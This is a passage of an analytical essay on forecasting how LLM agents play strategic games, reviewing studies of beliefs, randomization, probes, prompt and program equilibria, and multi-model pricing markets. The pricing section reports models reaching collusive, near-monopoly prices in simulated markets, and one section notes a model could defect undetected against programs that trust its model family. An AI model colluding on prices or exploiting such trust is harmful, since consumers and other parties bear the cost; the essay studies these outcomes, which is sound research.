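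These models could therefore reason nine or ten levels deep when told to, which suggests that a guess only a few levels deep in an ordinary guessing game reflects what a model expects of its opponents more than how far it can reason. However, in three of the games the right answer changes by a constant amount from level to level, so a model can multiply instead of reasoning through every step. The three stronger models still scored 71% to 87% in the fourth game, a ring of five players, where the sequence is less regular. The prompt also described the first few levels in words and named the higher ones by number. Sonnet began to fall short at about the point where the wording changed, so depth may not be the cause.

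An opponent with a stated level makes one definite choice, so this condition tests whether a model can respond to a point belief. It can't show how the model would respond to a mixed belief.

### Showing the opponent's past choices

The second condition comes closer. The model could look up 30 choices that the opponent had supposedly made in earlier games, and the prompt didn't mention levels. Zhang and Sarkar drew these choices from a logit formula, in which mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Even in the most precise of the three versions, the 30 choices were spread over several numbers.

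Accuracy was still high in the game above, but it fell in the others, to below 3% in one. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth of reasoning from its play. But they counted an answer as right only if it was the best reply to the choice this type of opponent makes most often. A model that believes the opponent will keep choosing as it did before should reply to the whole distribution of the opponent's choices, which can require a different answer.

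In their auction, two players bid from 0 to 10, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12 (a tie gives each player 6). According to the formula, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% of the time, and 7 or more about 13% of the time.

| Bid | Earns if the opponent is certain to bid 5 | Earns on average against the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.9 |
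| 8 | 4 | 3.6 |

The scoring counts 6 as right, but 7 earns more. The same calculation for every level and game gives the accuracy of a player that always makes the best reply to the full spread:

| Game | Accuracy of the four models | Accuracy of exact replies to the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 81–91% | 80% |
| Auction | 10–18% | 10% |
| Dividing a prize | 1–3% | 0% |
| Ring of five players | 55–66% | 44% |

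So the sharp drop in accuracy doesn't show that the models played badly. In the auction, a player who replied exactly to the spread would be within one level of the official answer 90% of the time, and the models were within one level 78% to 90% of the time. In the ring, the models gave the official answer more often than such a player would, so they must sometimes have replied to the most common choice when another reply was better.

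Two results that Zhang and Sarkar treat as mistakes make more sense in this light. Against a level-9 opponent in the game with numbers from 50 to 70, the official answer is 50, the best reply to 52. The models chose 70 instead in 64 of 80 trials. If the opponent were certain to pick 52, choosing 50 would earn 74. But it picks 52 only about 76% of the time, so 50 earns 68.3 on average, while 70 earns 70 for certain. (A choice of 68 does very slightly better than either.)

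They also found that the models went several steps too far against level-0 opponents, which choose at random in this condition. In the game about dividing a prize of 20, the official reply is to demand 19, which earns 1.7 on average against random demands, while a demand of 10 earns 9.

None of this proves that the models held mixed beliefs. Two players can be equally accurate and still make different choices, and almost any sensible demand counts as wrong in the prize game. The near misses in the auction could also be one bid too low, which a reply to the spread wouldn't explain. Zhang and Sarkar say they have released their logs, so someone could check each choice against the 30 numbers the model saw.

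The scoring also affects another of Zhang and Sarkar's conclusions, that models did better when they wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Qwen's accuracy, for example, was 30% with such statements and 12% without. But accuracy here means replying to the most common choice, so the difference could arise because models gave less weight to the spread of opponents' choices when they wrote such statements. Zhang and Sarkar do allow for mixed beliefs in a separate measure, which checks whether a choice is the best reply to the distribution the model described.

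### A game that could tell the difference

A game can separate the two kinds of belief only if it has an action that is a best reply to some mixture of the opponent's choices but not to any single choice, such as H in the A/B/H game. An experimenter could tell a model that half of a large pool always plays X, that the other half always plays Y, and that it will play against one member chosen at random. A model that replies to the mixture will choose H. A model that replies only to the choice it considers more likely, or to one of the two drawn at random as in Kang's sampling rule, will choose A or B.

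The auction and the number game have no such action. A bid of 7 is the best reply to a belief spread around 5, but also to certainty that the opponent will bid 6. We can interpret the bid only if we know what data the model received, and even then the model may have misread the data.

The experiment also needs a version in which the whole pool plays X. H then earns 2 where A would earn 3, and risk aversion can't explain choosing H because neither option carries any risk. A model that still chooses H probably does so only because it looks safe. Between these extremes, the experimenter can vary the share of X gradually. A model that maximizes its average payoff should switch from H to A when the share passes two-thirds, and a more risk-averse model should switch later.

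The tracker game would give a finer measure, since the best reply to an avoider pool in which 70% choose 1 is 0.7. But a model could give this answer by repeating the percentage in the prompt, whereas in the A/B/H game it has to work out what the percentage implies.

Experiments that give a language model the exact mix of its opponents seem to be rare. In a few others, the model could discover a pattern through repeated play. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program tended to repeat an action that had won and change one that had lost, and the other tended to do the reverse. Both chose partly at random, so even a model that had worked out the rule would have needed a mixed belief about the program's next move.

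In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), humans and language models played 40 rounds of the same game against a program that reasons to a set level. The humans faced programs at three levels, but each model faced only one. Comparing the models' results across levels can show which opponents are harder for them, but not whether a model changes its approach when the opponent changes.

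Every action in rock-paper-scissors is a best reply to some definite choice, so one round can't reveal the form of a player's belief. But when the opponent's mix is known, a round can still reveal whether a player looks only at the most common choice. Suppose an opponent plays rock 45% of the time, scissors 40% and paper 15%, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Paper beats the most common choice but earns only 0.05 on average, because it often loses to scissors, while rock earns 0.25.

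### Holding a mixed belief is not the same as mixing

Several studies test whether models can randomize. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models a version of Matching Pennies with unequal payoffs, in which a player should choose Heads with a probability that depends on the payoffs. As that probability changed, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped from one choice to the other instead of adjusting gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed more complicated patterns, which were also wrong. When almost the same game was described differently, the models became less likely to look for the game theory solution, and their choices became more erratic.

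One would expect a player with a mixed belief to jump suddenly from one action to another. For example, the row player switches from H to A at two-thirds and has no reason to randomize on either side of that point. So a model that never mixes its actions may still assign probabilities across its opponents' choices.

A model's failure to randomize does matter when opponents can predict its choices. If every copy of a model chooses Heads in Matching Pennies, an opponent who has met one copy can beat all the others. For the pool to play the equilibrium, the randomness would then have to come from differences between its agents, as it does in Nash's account.

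### Recalling a familiar game

A model can also choose well because it has read about the game, without considering its opponent. The prisoner's dilemma and the game of guessing two-thirds of the average appear in many textbooks. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to remove this advantage by using random payoff tables without names or stories. The games were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model from 2026, had to write down equilibrium strategies for both players. It succeeded if the amounts each player could gain by departing from them alone added up to little, and the best of four attempts counted.

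| Share of games solved | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| The same model shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| After training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |

Nie and colleagues report that the untrained model was perfect on textbook games and conclude that it had memorized them. They may be right, but textbook games also tend to have simpler solutions than random ones. In the last row, a rule that never randomizes beats the untrained model by a wide margin, so a model could do well on the smaller games without being able to find a mixed equilibrium.

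Some of the failures may also have come from the required output format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a readable answer only 8% of the time, so its score of about 1% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

The training results are more convincing evidence of computation, because the trained model solved most 5×5 games after training only on smaller ones. Nie and colleagues then hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables, filling the extra rows and columns so that repeatedly eliminating dominated actions would leave the original game. The trained model solved 95% of these, but only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games and 6% of 12×12 games in which random payoffs surrounded the 3×3 game. The untrained model solved none of the 12×12 games. The trained model had apparently learned to ignore dominated actions, which is the first step in working out which actions are rationalizable.

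In these experiments, the model proposed both players' strategies and a formula scored them, so the model had no opponent. The study can therefore help judge whether a model can calculate an equilibrium, but not what the model would expect of another player or how it would respond.

Changing the payoffs of a well-known game is a cleaner test of recall, because the game stays equally simple. Zhang and Sarkar describe a 2026 study by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after new payoffs had moved the equilibrium. A forecaster who watched such a model play only the standard version could easily think it was responding to its opponents' incentives.

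Alekseenko and colleagues changed only the story of the guessing game, turning it into a television contest in which players put stones into a pot. The models still generally guessed lower against more sophisticated opponents, but their guesses sometimes changed a lot. GPT-4o's average guess against a game theory audience fell from 20.5 to 7.6, and Llama 4 Maverick guessed exactly 0 every time in 10 of the 16 scenarios. The contest kept the range from 0 to 100 and the fraction of the average, so the models may still have recognized the game. A forecaster would do better to treat these changes as a measure of how much the wording matters than as proof that the models reasoned through the game instead of recalling it.

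### Newer models in repeated games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 38 games and 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. The prompts gave the actions arbitrary labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect".

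The models played fairly similarly in coordination games and in games that test depth of reasoning. They differed most in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing a model's developer helped predict its cooperation more than knowing its size or reasoning ability did. A pool of models from several developers is therefore a mixed population for a forecaster, even if all the models can solve the same games.

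In the last of ten rounds, as in a single-round game, no belief about the opponent can justify cooperation. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time. Either they value something besides their own payoff or they don't apply this argument, and Affonso can't rule out either explanation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. The older Qwen models that Teo tested showed no such drop at the end of the public goods game, a finding that doesn't carry over to newer models.

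Gemini's pattern is the best reply to tit-for-tat. With Affonso's payoffs, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32, compared with 30 for starting to defect one round earlier. But this doesn't show that Gemini was certain it faced tit-for-tat. A player who thought the opponent might be either tit-for-tat or a program that always defects could also cooperate first to see how the opponent responded, and would make the same ten choices if the opponent cooperated back.

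A model's record can also go out of date quickly. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. If a company upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, which cooperated 6.3% of the time, defection would rise from about 50% to 94%. This is far less than the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of, but it is enough to change the best reply for an opponent that cooperates only when it expects cooperation in return.

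## Do language models act on what they believe about opponents?

Every prediction so far assumes that a player chooses a best reply to its belief. When a language model doesn't, the failure is called a belief-action gap. If this happens often, a forecaster could know exactly what a model expects of its opponents and still predict the wrong choice. To detect a gap, researchers need a measure of the belief that doesn't depend on the choice. They can ask the model what it expects, or try to infer the belief from the numbers it computes before choosing.

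### Reading expectations from inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did both with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- repeated games with two actions, against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability;
- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game;
- The Chameleon, a party game in which all but one of the players know a secret word and try to spot the one who doesn't.

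A language model passes its prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded some of these numbers just before the model chose its action. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict from these numbers something the model hadn't been told, such as how often its opponent would choose A. They tested the probe on games they hadn't used to fit it, and also asked the model in words for the same prediction.

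The probes beat the models' stated answers on four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder, untrained readout. A forecaster who relies on what a model says about its opponent may therefore underestimate the information the model has.

The probes were less accurate when the models had to combine several steps. In one test, the opponent was one of two types. When the types differed only in how often they chose A, the probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to guessing.

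The decoded beliefs also got worse during long interactions. Sobotka and colleagues compared how much the beliefs changed after each action by the opponent with how much they should have changed under Bayes' rule. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games, and by turn 3 in the other two games. In the two-action games, Llama's belief changes were about the right size early on but too small later.

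### Would better replies earn more?

To test whether these beliefs affect choices, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In about 70% of the two-action games, compared with 50% expected by chance, this moved the model's choices closer to those it made when it actually faced such an opponent. The shift did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker or for the models in The Chameleon, though the cruder readout may explain the Chameleon result.

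A weak effect can be consistent with perfect play. The payoffs in the two-action games were random, so in about half of them one action was better whatever the opponent did, and a perfect player would ignore the shift.

They found that a best reply to the decoded belief would earn more than the model's own play in about 95% of the two-action games. The comparison uses the probabilities that a model gives to its two actions, so a model that gives the better action a 90% probability still earns less than the best reply. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models chose the worse action 95% of the time, and they in fact did better than a coin toss.

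A more informative measure is how far a model gets from random play towards perfect play. Llama covered 34.4% of this distance, which is what it would achieve by choosing the better action about 67% of the time. Wrong beliefs alone are unlikely to explain such a low figure. Suppose the opponent's probability of choosing A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A player that always chose the best reply to its belief would then do as follows:

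| What the player believes about the opponent | Distance covered from random to perfect play |
|---|---|
| The opponent's true probabilities | 100% |
| Both actions are equally likely, in every game | 87% |
| The opponent will choose A, in every game | 62% |
| The opponent will choose whichever action it in fact chooses less often | 31% |

Llama did only slightly better than the player in the last row, whose beliefs are about as wrong as they could be. Some obvious differences in goals wouldn't explain the result either. A player that knew the opponent's probabilities would still cover about 70% of the distance if it cared equally about both players' payoffs, or if it wanted to beat its opponent by as much as possible.

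Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how the model turns its information into a choice. Part of the problem is that the model favors the letter A. When A was the best reply, the model often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B much less when B was best. It still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed choices considerably, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs.

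The size of the gap depends on the task, though. In the games where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best reply to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the payoffs and past actions without working out the type. The prompt for the ordinary games also said that players might adapt, although the opponent never did. Some choices that reduced the payoff in one round could therefore have made sense as part of a longer plan.

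### Is a decodable fact a belief?

A probe shows that a model's internal numbers contain some information, but the model may not use that information to choose. Its choice may depend on a different or richer estimate that the probe captures only in part, which could explain why shifting the numbers had a weak effect.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that they define a belief as an accurate estimate that a linear formula can read from the model's internal numbers when it makes a choice, whether or not the model uses that estimate. Each later component of the model starts by applying a linear formula to the same numbers, so it could easily use the estimate. If the model's choice doesn't make use of it, they count that as a belief-action gap, whatever the mechanism. They add that the payoff comparison doesn't involve changing any of these numbers.

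This is a good defence of the claim that the models waste information. A forecaster still needs to know which estimate a model bases its choice on, because a model that responds well to a poor estimate needs different treatment from one that ignores a good estimate.

The probe might also be working out the answer itself from past actions stored in Llama's activations. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the actions and payoffs in Llama's prompt. This formula did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or the opponent's type. The probe did much better, so Llama must have done some of the computation itself.

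For the opponent's strategy, however, the formula was nearly as accurate as the probe, since it needed little more than a count of past actions. The 95% result depends on the opponent's strategy, so it shows that Llama made poor use of information in its prompt, but not that Llama formed a belief and then ignored it.

The models' stated beliefs are better evidence of a gap between belief and action, because best replies to those beliefs would also have done better than the models' actual choices. But asking a model for its beliefs may prompt a calculation that it does not make when asked only for an action.

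### Models that reason before they choose

Sobotka and colleagues also tested the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and showed little letter bias. Their belief updates still got worse over time, but more slowly.

Best replies to GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. This increase matters for predictions that depend on the form of beliefs, because a strategy like H, which is a best reply to a mixed belief but not to any point belief, can exist only in games with at least three actions. The researchers don't report this comparison for the reasoning models, so their results don't show how large the gap is for the strongest systems they tested.

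*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives some evidence that reasoning connects beliefs to choices. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five simple programs. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured which program it thought it faced and whether it would cooperate. The model usually settled on a belief before an action. Against a program that always defected, its belief typically stabilized 29% of the way through the reasoning and its action at 98%. Against most opponents, the model was more likely to choose the best action when its belief was right.

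The experiment also shows that a model can choose badly because its belief is wrong, even when it acts on what it believes. The model could see only the last ten rounds. After a long run of mutual defection, those rounds look the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The model then often thought that its opponent always defects and kept defecting, which would be a good reply to such an opponent.

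A model can also choose well when its belief about the opponent is wrong. When the opponent chose at random, the model identified that strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87%.

### Predicting the people a model plays

A model can also misjudge how it will act. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. The researchers asked three older models how traits such as age would affect the amount sent, then had the models play the game as 50 invented people with different traits.

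When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving the models the rules before they predicted didn't help. Reminding them of their own predictions made both Llama models more consistent but reduced Gemma's correlation from 0.40 to about 0. In most cases, the models were worse at predicting a character's moves the further ahead they looked, from one round to six.

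These beliefs are about the characters the models play, so the results don't directly test whether models play best replies to what they believe about opponents. The rankings may also be noisy, because dividing 50 people by a trait leaves small groups. The study does show that a forecaster can't rely on asking a model what it will do.

### Choosing in the right proportions

A mixed equilibrium may require a player to choose an action 25% of the time, for example. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, separates working out the right proportion from carrying it out. He tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in this version of Matching Pennies:

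| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever the value of $k$, because that makes the column player indifferent. The column player chooses Left with probability $1/k$. Yet when $k$ was 8, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time as the row player. Similarly, 96% of people chose Top in an earlier experiment.

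This departs from equilibrium, but it can still be a good reply. Top is the best choice for a row player that puts the chance of Left above 1/8. As the column player, Luna chose Left 23% of the time. Against a pool of such opponents, Top would earn 2.6 on average and Bottom 1.8.

The models were also bad at following proportions that Foster gave them. When he told them to choose between two letters with stated, unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini always chose the letter with the higher probability, and Luna chose the other letter in only 6 of 960 answers. *Failure to Mix* found the same problem in older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2% of trials when the prompt asked for 45%.

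When the models were aiming for an even split, showing them their previous choices brought most of them close to it, but largely because they alternated. Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas independent coin tosses would produce an even split in about 12 of 48. An opponent could exploit such a regular pattern even though the overall proportions are right.

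Access to a random number generator almost solved this problem, cutting the average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what exact randomizing would produce. But in Matching Pennies, the models didn't always use the tool. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when $k$ was 2, but in only 7% when $k$ was 4 or 8. Even with the tool available, an opponent who knew the models' habits could earn 4% to 14% more against four of them than in equilibrium. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

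### Why a population can still mix

A pool can match a mixed equilibrium even if none of its members randomizes, as Nash's account of large populations allows. When $k$ was 2 in Foster's experiment, for example, models without a random number generator nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so the row players as a group chose Top about half the time, as in equilibrium.

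A column player that couldn't see the prompts would face an even chance of Top and earn 1.5 on average whatever it did. If it knew the order in each prompt, it could earn nearly 2. If every deployed agent had the same prompt, almost the whole pool would choose the same action. Individual habits average out only if they differ across the pool and opponents can't tell which agent has which habit. The preference for Top when $k$ was 8 didn't average out, because all six models shared it.

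A simulation can also leave the randomizing to ordinary software. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) uses one language model to represent each group of similar travellers. After each simulated day, the model identifies the routes that worked well, and a fixed rule raises their probabilities. The software then draws each traveller's route independently.

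When a fixed rule controlled part of the update, traffic in three simulated road networks stayed stable and came close to an equilibrium in which no traveller could save time by switching routes. When the language models controlled the whole update, traffic kept fluctuating. The stability is partly due to the fixed rule, which makes smaller changes as time passes. But the simulation shows that a model can help predict what share of a population makes each choice even if the model can't randomize.

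### Wrong belief, wrong reply or different payoffs?

Suppose 55% of the column players in the A/B/H game choose X, and a forecaster knows this but tells nobody. H earns the row player 2, while A earns 1.65 on average, so the forecaster predicts that the agent, playing row, will choose H. The agent chooses A instead. The forecaster can't tell why from this choice alone, but changing one part of the situation at a time can help.

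| Cause | Example | Change that should lead the agent to choose H |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | It thinks that 80% of the pool plays X | Tell it the true shares |
| Wrong reply | It knows the shares but favours the letter A | Give the options new labels |
| Different payoffs | It values the partner's payoff as much as its own | Replace the partner with a random draw that affects nobody else |

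In the last example, A is worth $4\times 0.55=2.2$ to the agent, because the agent and its partner earn 4 in total when their formats match. H is worth only 2, because the partner gets nothing when the agent chooses H.

The experimenter should first correct the agent's belief and ask it to repeat the shares, in case it misread them. If it still chooses A, new labels and a random draw can help separate the other two causes. But an agent that likes risk may keep choosing A in both tests, because it prefers a chance of earning 3 to a certain 2.

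To identify such an agent, the experimenter can raise H's payoff until the agent chooses H at an even split, then vary the shares. If the agent has stable preferences over its payoffs, it should switch from H to A when X's share reaches some threshold, and from H to B when Y's share reaches the same threshold. An agent that switches to A at 75% X but to B at 60% Y isn't responding to the payoffs and shares alone, and probably has a bias towards one of the options.

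The forecaster's next prediction should depend on the cause. Suppose everyone learns that the share of X has fallen from 55% to 45%. The agent with the wrong belief should now choose H. The agent that favours the letter A will stay with A, and the agent that values its partner's payoff will switch to B.

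## How should deployed agent interactions be tested and forecast?

When an agent chooses between A, B and H, its operator has also chosen the prompt, and a developer may have written code that overrides the model in some cases. Before predicting anything, a forecaster has to decide which of these choices to treat as the strategy. That decision affects which strategies are reasonable and sometimes whether an equilibrium exists. For example, the price game has an equilibrium if firms must charge whole numbers but none if they can charge any price above 0.

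### Prompts as strategies

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) treats the prompt as the strategy. Each player has a fixed language model, which turns a prompt and the player's information into probabilities over actions. A prompt's payoff is the expected payoff of those actions. In an LLM-Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to another available prompt.

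Suppose the row player's operator in the A/B/H game can choose between two prompts. Given a prompt to seek a perfect match, the model chooses A and B half the time each. Given a prompt to be cautious, it chooses H 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. The first prompt earns 1.5 on average whichever format the partner reads, and the second earns 1.9, so the operator should use the cautious prompt under any belief, point or mixed. No point belief could justify H when the strategies were actions, but now that they are prompts, the row player chooses H 80% of the time.

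The form of the belief matters again if the operator can also write "always choose A" and "always choose B". The cautious prompt is then a best reply only if the probability of X is between about 37% and 63%. So the forecaster needs to know both which prompts operators would consider and which actions the agents can take.

Zhu applies Nash's theorem to prompts to prove that an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many prompts and may randomize between them. Any limit on prompt length makes the set of prompts finite, though far too large to search. A prompt game can have a pure equilibrium when the underlying game has none. In Matching Pennies, if a prompt existed that made each model show heads exactly half the time, both players could use it and neither would gain by switching. Foster's results suggest that such a prompt would have to give the model a random number generator.

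Zhu also shows that extra prompts can't hurt a player if the opponent's behaviour is fixed. They may hurt if the opponent responds to them.

### Programs that read each other

An operator can also commit to a program that reads the opponent's code before choosing an action. In a program equilibrium, a concept Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player can gain by submitting a different program.

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 0. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. A player that submits anything else against CliqueBot earns at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Defection dominates cooperation when players choose actions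 directly, but not when they submit programs, because the opponent's action can then depend on which program the player submits. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

CliqueBot does poorly in a mixed population because renaming a single variable is enough to end cooperation. If 60% of a pool runs one version and 40% runs another, the first group averages 2.2 and the second 1.8, whereas everyone would get 3 if the whole pool ran the same version.

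*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs whose behavior depends less on how the opponent's code is written. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two copies cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

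Predictions become much less precise when the strategies are programs instead of actions. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a forecaster who treats actions as the strategies predicts one outcome, while one who treats programs as the strategies can rule out very little except average payoffs below 1. An equilibrium always exists if players can randomize, the set of programs is finite, and every program finishes running. The last condition can fail because two programs that simulate each other may never stop.

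Most deployed agents can't read each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a belief about the opponent's program. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more informative beliefs allowed more cooperation. But the content of the belief also matters. If a program cooperates after learning only that its opponent belongs to the same model family, another operator could instruct a model from that family to defect and earn 5 without being detected.

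Language models can read simple programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. But the right answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates, and a player should treat those two very differently. It would be more useful to test whether models can predict how a program reacts to defection.

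The choice of strategy set depends on what people can change before the forecast date. The prompt and model are fixed during a single encounter, so actions are the natural strategies to use. Over several months, operators can rewrite prompts and switch models, and a provider like those in Shaki and colleagues' model can change its instructions to a whole population of clients.

### Testing against one opponent at a time

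Suppose a developer tests the data-format agent against partners that always choose X, and then against partners that always choose Y. The agent chooses A in the first test and B in the second, and everyone gets the best possible payoff, which is 1 for the partners. In a market that contains both kinds of partner, the agent will choose H every time if between 1/3 and 2/3 of the partners choose X and it can't tell which kind it has met. The partners will then earn nothing, although the tests might have led the developer to expect a mixture of A and B.

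To find H, the developer has to draw a new, unlabelled partner for each encounter. If the agent instead plays 50 rounds with one partner, it will learn that partner's format and go back to A or B. The developer also has to vary the share of each opponent type, and can use the payoffs to choose which shares to test, in this case those just above and below 1/3 and 2/3. Choosing shares this way matters more as the number of types grows. In steps of 10%, there are 11 mixtures of two types, 1,001 of five and 92,378 of ten.

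A pricing experiment shows how unreliable same-model tests can be. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four inexpensive models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model) run firms in a simulated market with four sellers. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and the firms couldn't communicate. Each type of market ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. Profits are scored on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would earn.

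Markets with four copies of the same model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. A developer might expect a mixed market to score the average of its models' scores.

| Models in the market | Expected from same-model tests | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 |
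| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 |

With 20 runs per market, most of these differences could be due to chance. Lee finds that only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the same-model average. The increases in markets with Gemini aren't significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures.

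In mixed markets, Gemini opened at a price of 3.00 in every run, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and also settled at the highest price. Its rivals settled a few cents lower and took more of the customers, so Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A firm that had tested Gemini only against other copies of Gemini would have seen high profits and no sign of this problem.

GPT's average price of 2.62 was high enough to drive customers away, so its negative score doesn't mean that its markets were competitive. Prices settled in at most 5 of 20 runs in each type of market that included GPT, compared with at least 14 in every other type.

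### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster can combine the tests and concepts in six steps:

1. Specify the strategy set and each player's payoffs.
2. Estimate how common each kind of opponent is, and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Work out which strategies survive with point beliefs and which survive with mixed beliefs.
4. Measure the agents' beliefs and use them to narrow the prediction.
5. Allow for mistakes.
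6. Check the forecast on populations that played no part in the estimates.

In the A/B/H game, suppose the forecaster observes 50 randomly drawn column agents, and 30 of them choose X. The estimated share choosing X is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. The forecaster then asks the row agents for the probability that their next partner will choose X. Of them, 70% answer between 1/3 and 2/3, 25% answer higher and 5% answer lower. In separate tests with known shares, row agents choose the best reply 80% of the time and each of the other two options 10% of the time.

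| Information used | Forecast for the row agents |
|---|---|
| Payoffs, with point beliefs | A or B |
| Payoffs, with mixed beliefs | A, B or H |
| Payoffs and the column pool's estimated shares | H, or possibly A |
| Payoffs and the row agents' measured beliefs | 70% H, 25% A, 5% B |
| The same, with mistakes | 59% H, 27.5% A, 13.5% B |

The third row assumes that the row agents know the shares about as well as the forecaster does. That assumption rules out B, but the fourth row includes B again because some agents are wrong about the pool. The third row shows what the agents should do, so a forecaster who wants to predict what they will do also needs the fourth.

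For the third step, a computer can check each strategy in a finite two-player game by solving a linear program to find whether a mixed strategy dominates it. The other steps need more judgement.

The second step needs more data when the estimate is close to a threshold. If the true share of X is 60%, the forecaster has to observe about 200 agents before the interval is likely to exclude 2/3. The effective sample may also be smaller than the number of agents. If the 50 column agents are ten copies each of five models, and copies always act alike, there are only five independent observations, and the interval runs from 23% to 88%.

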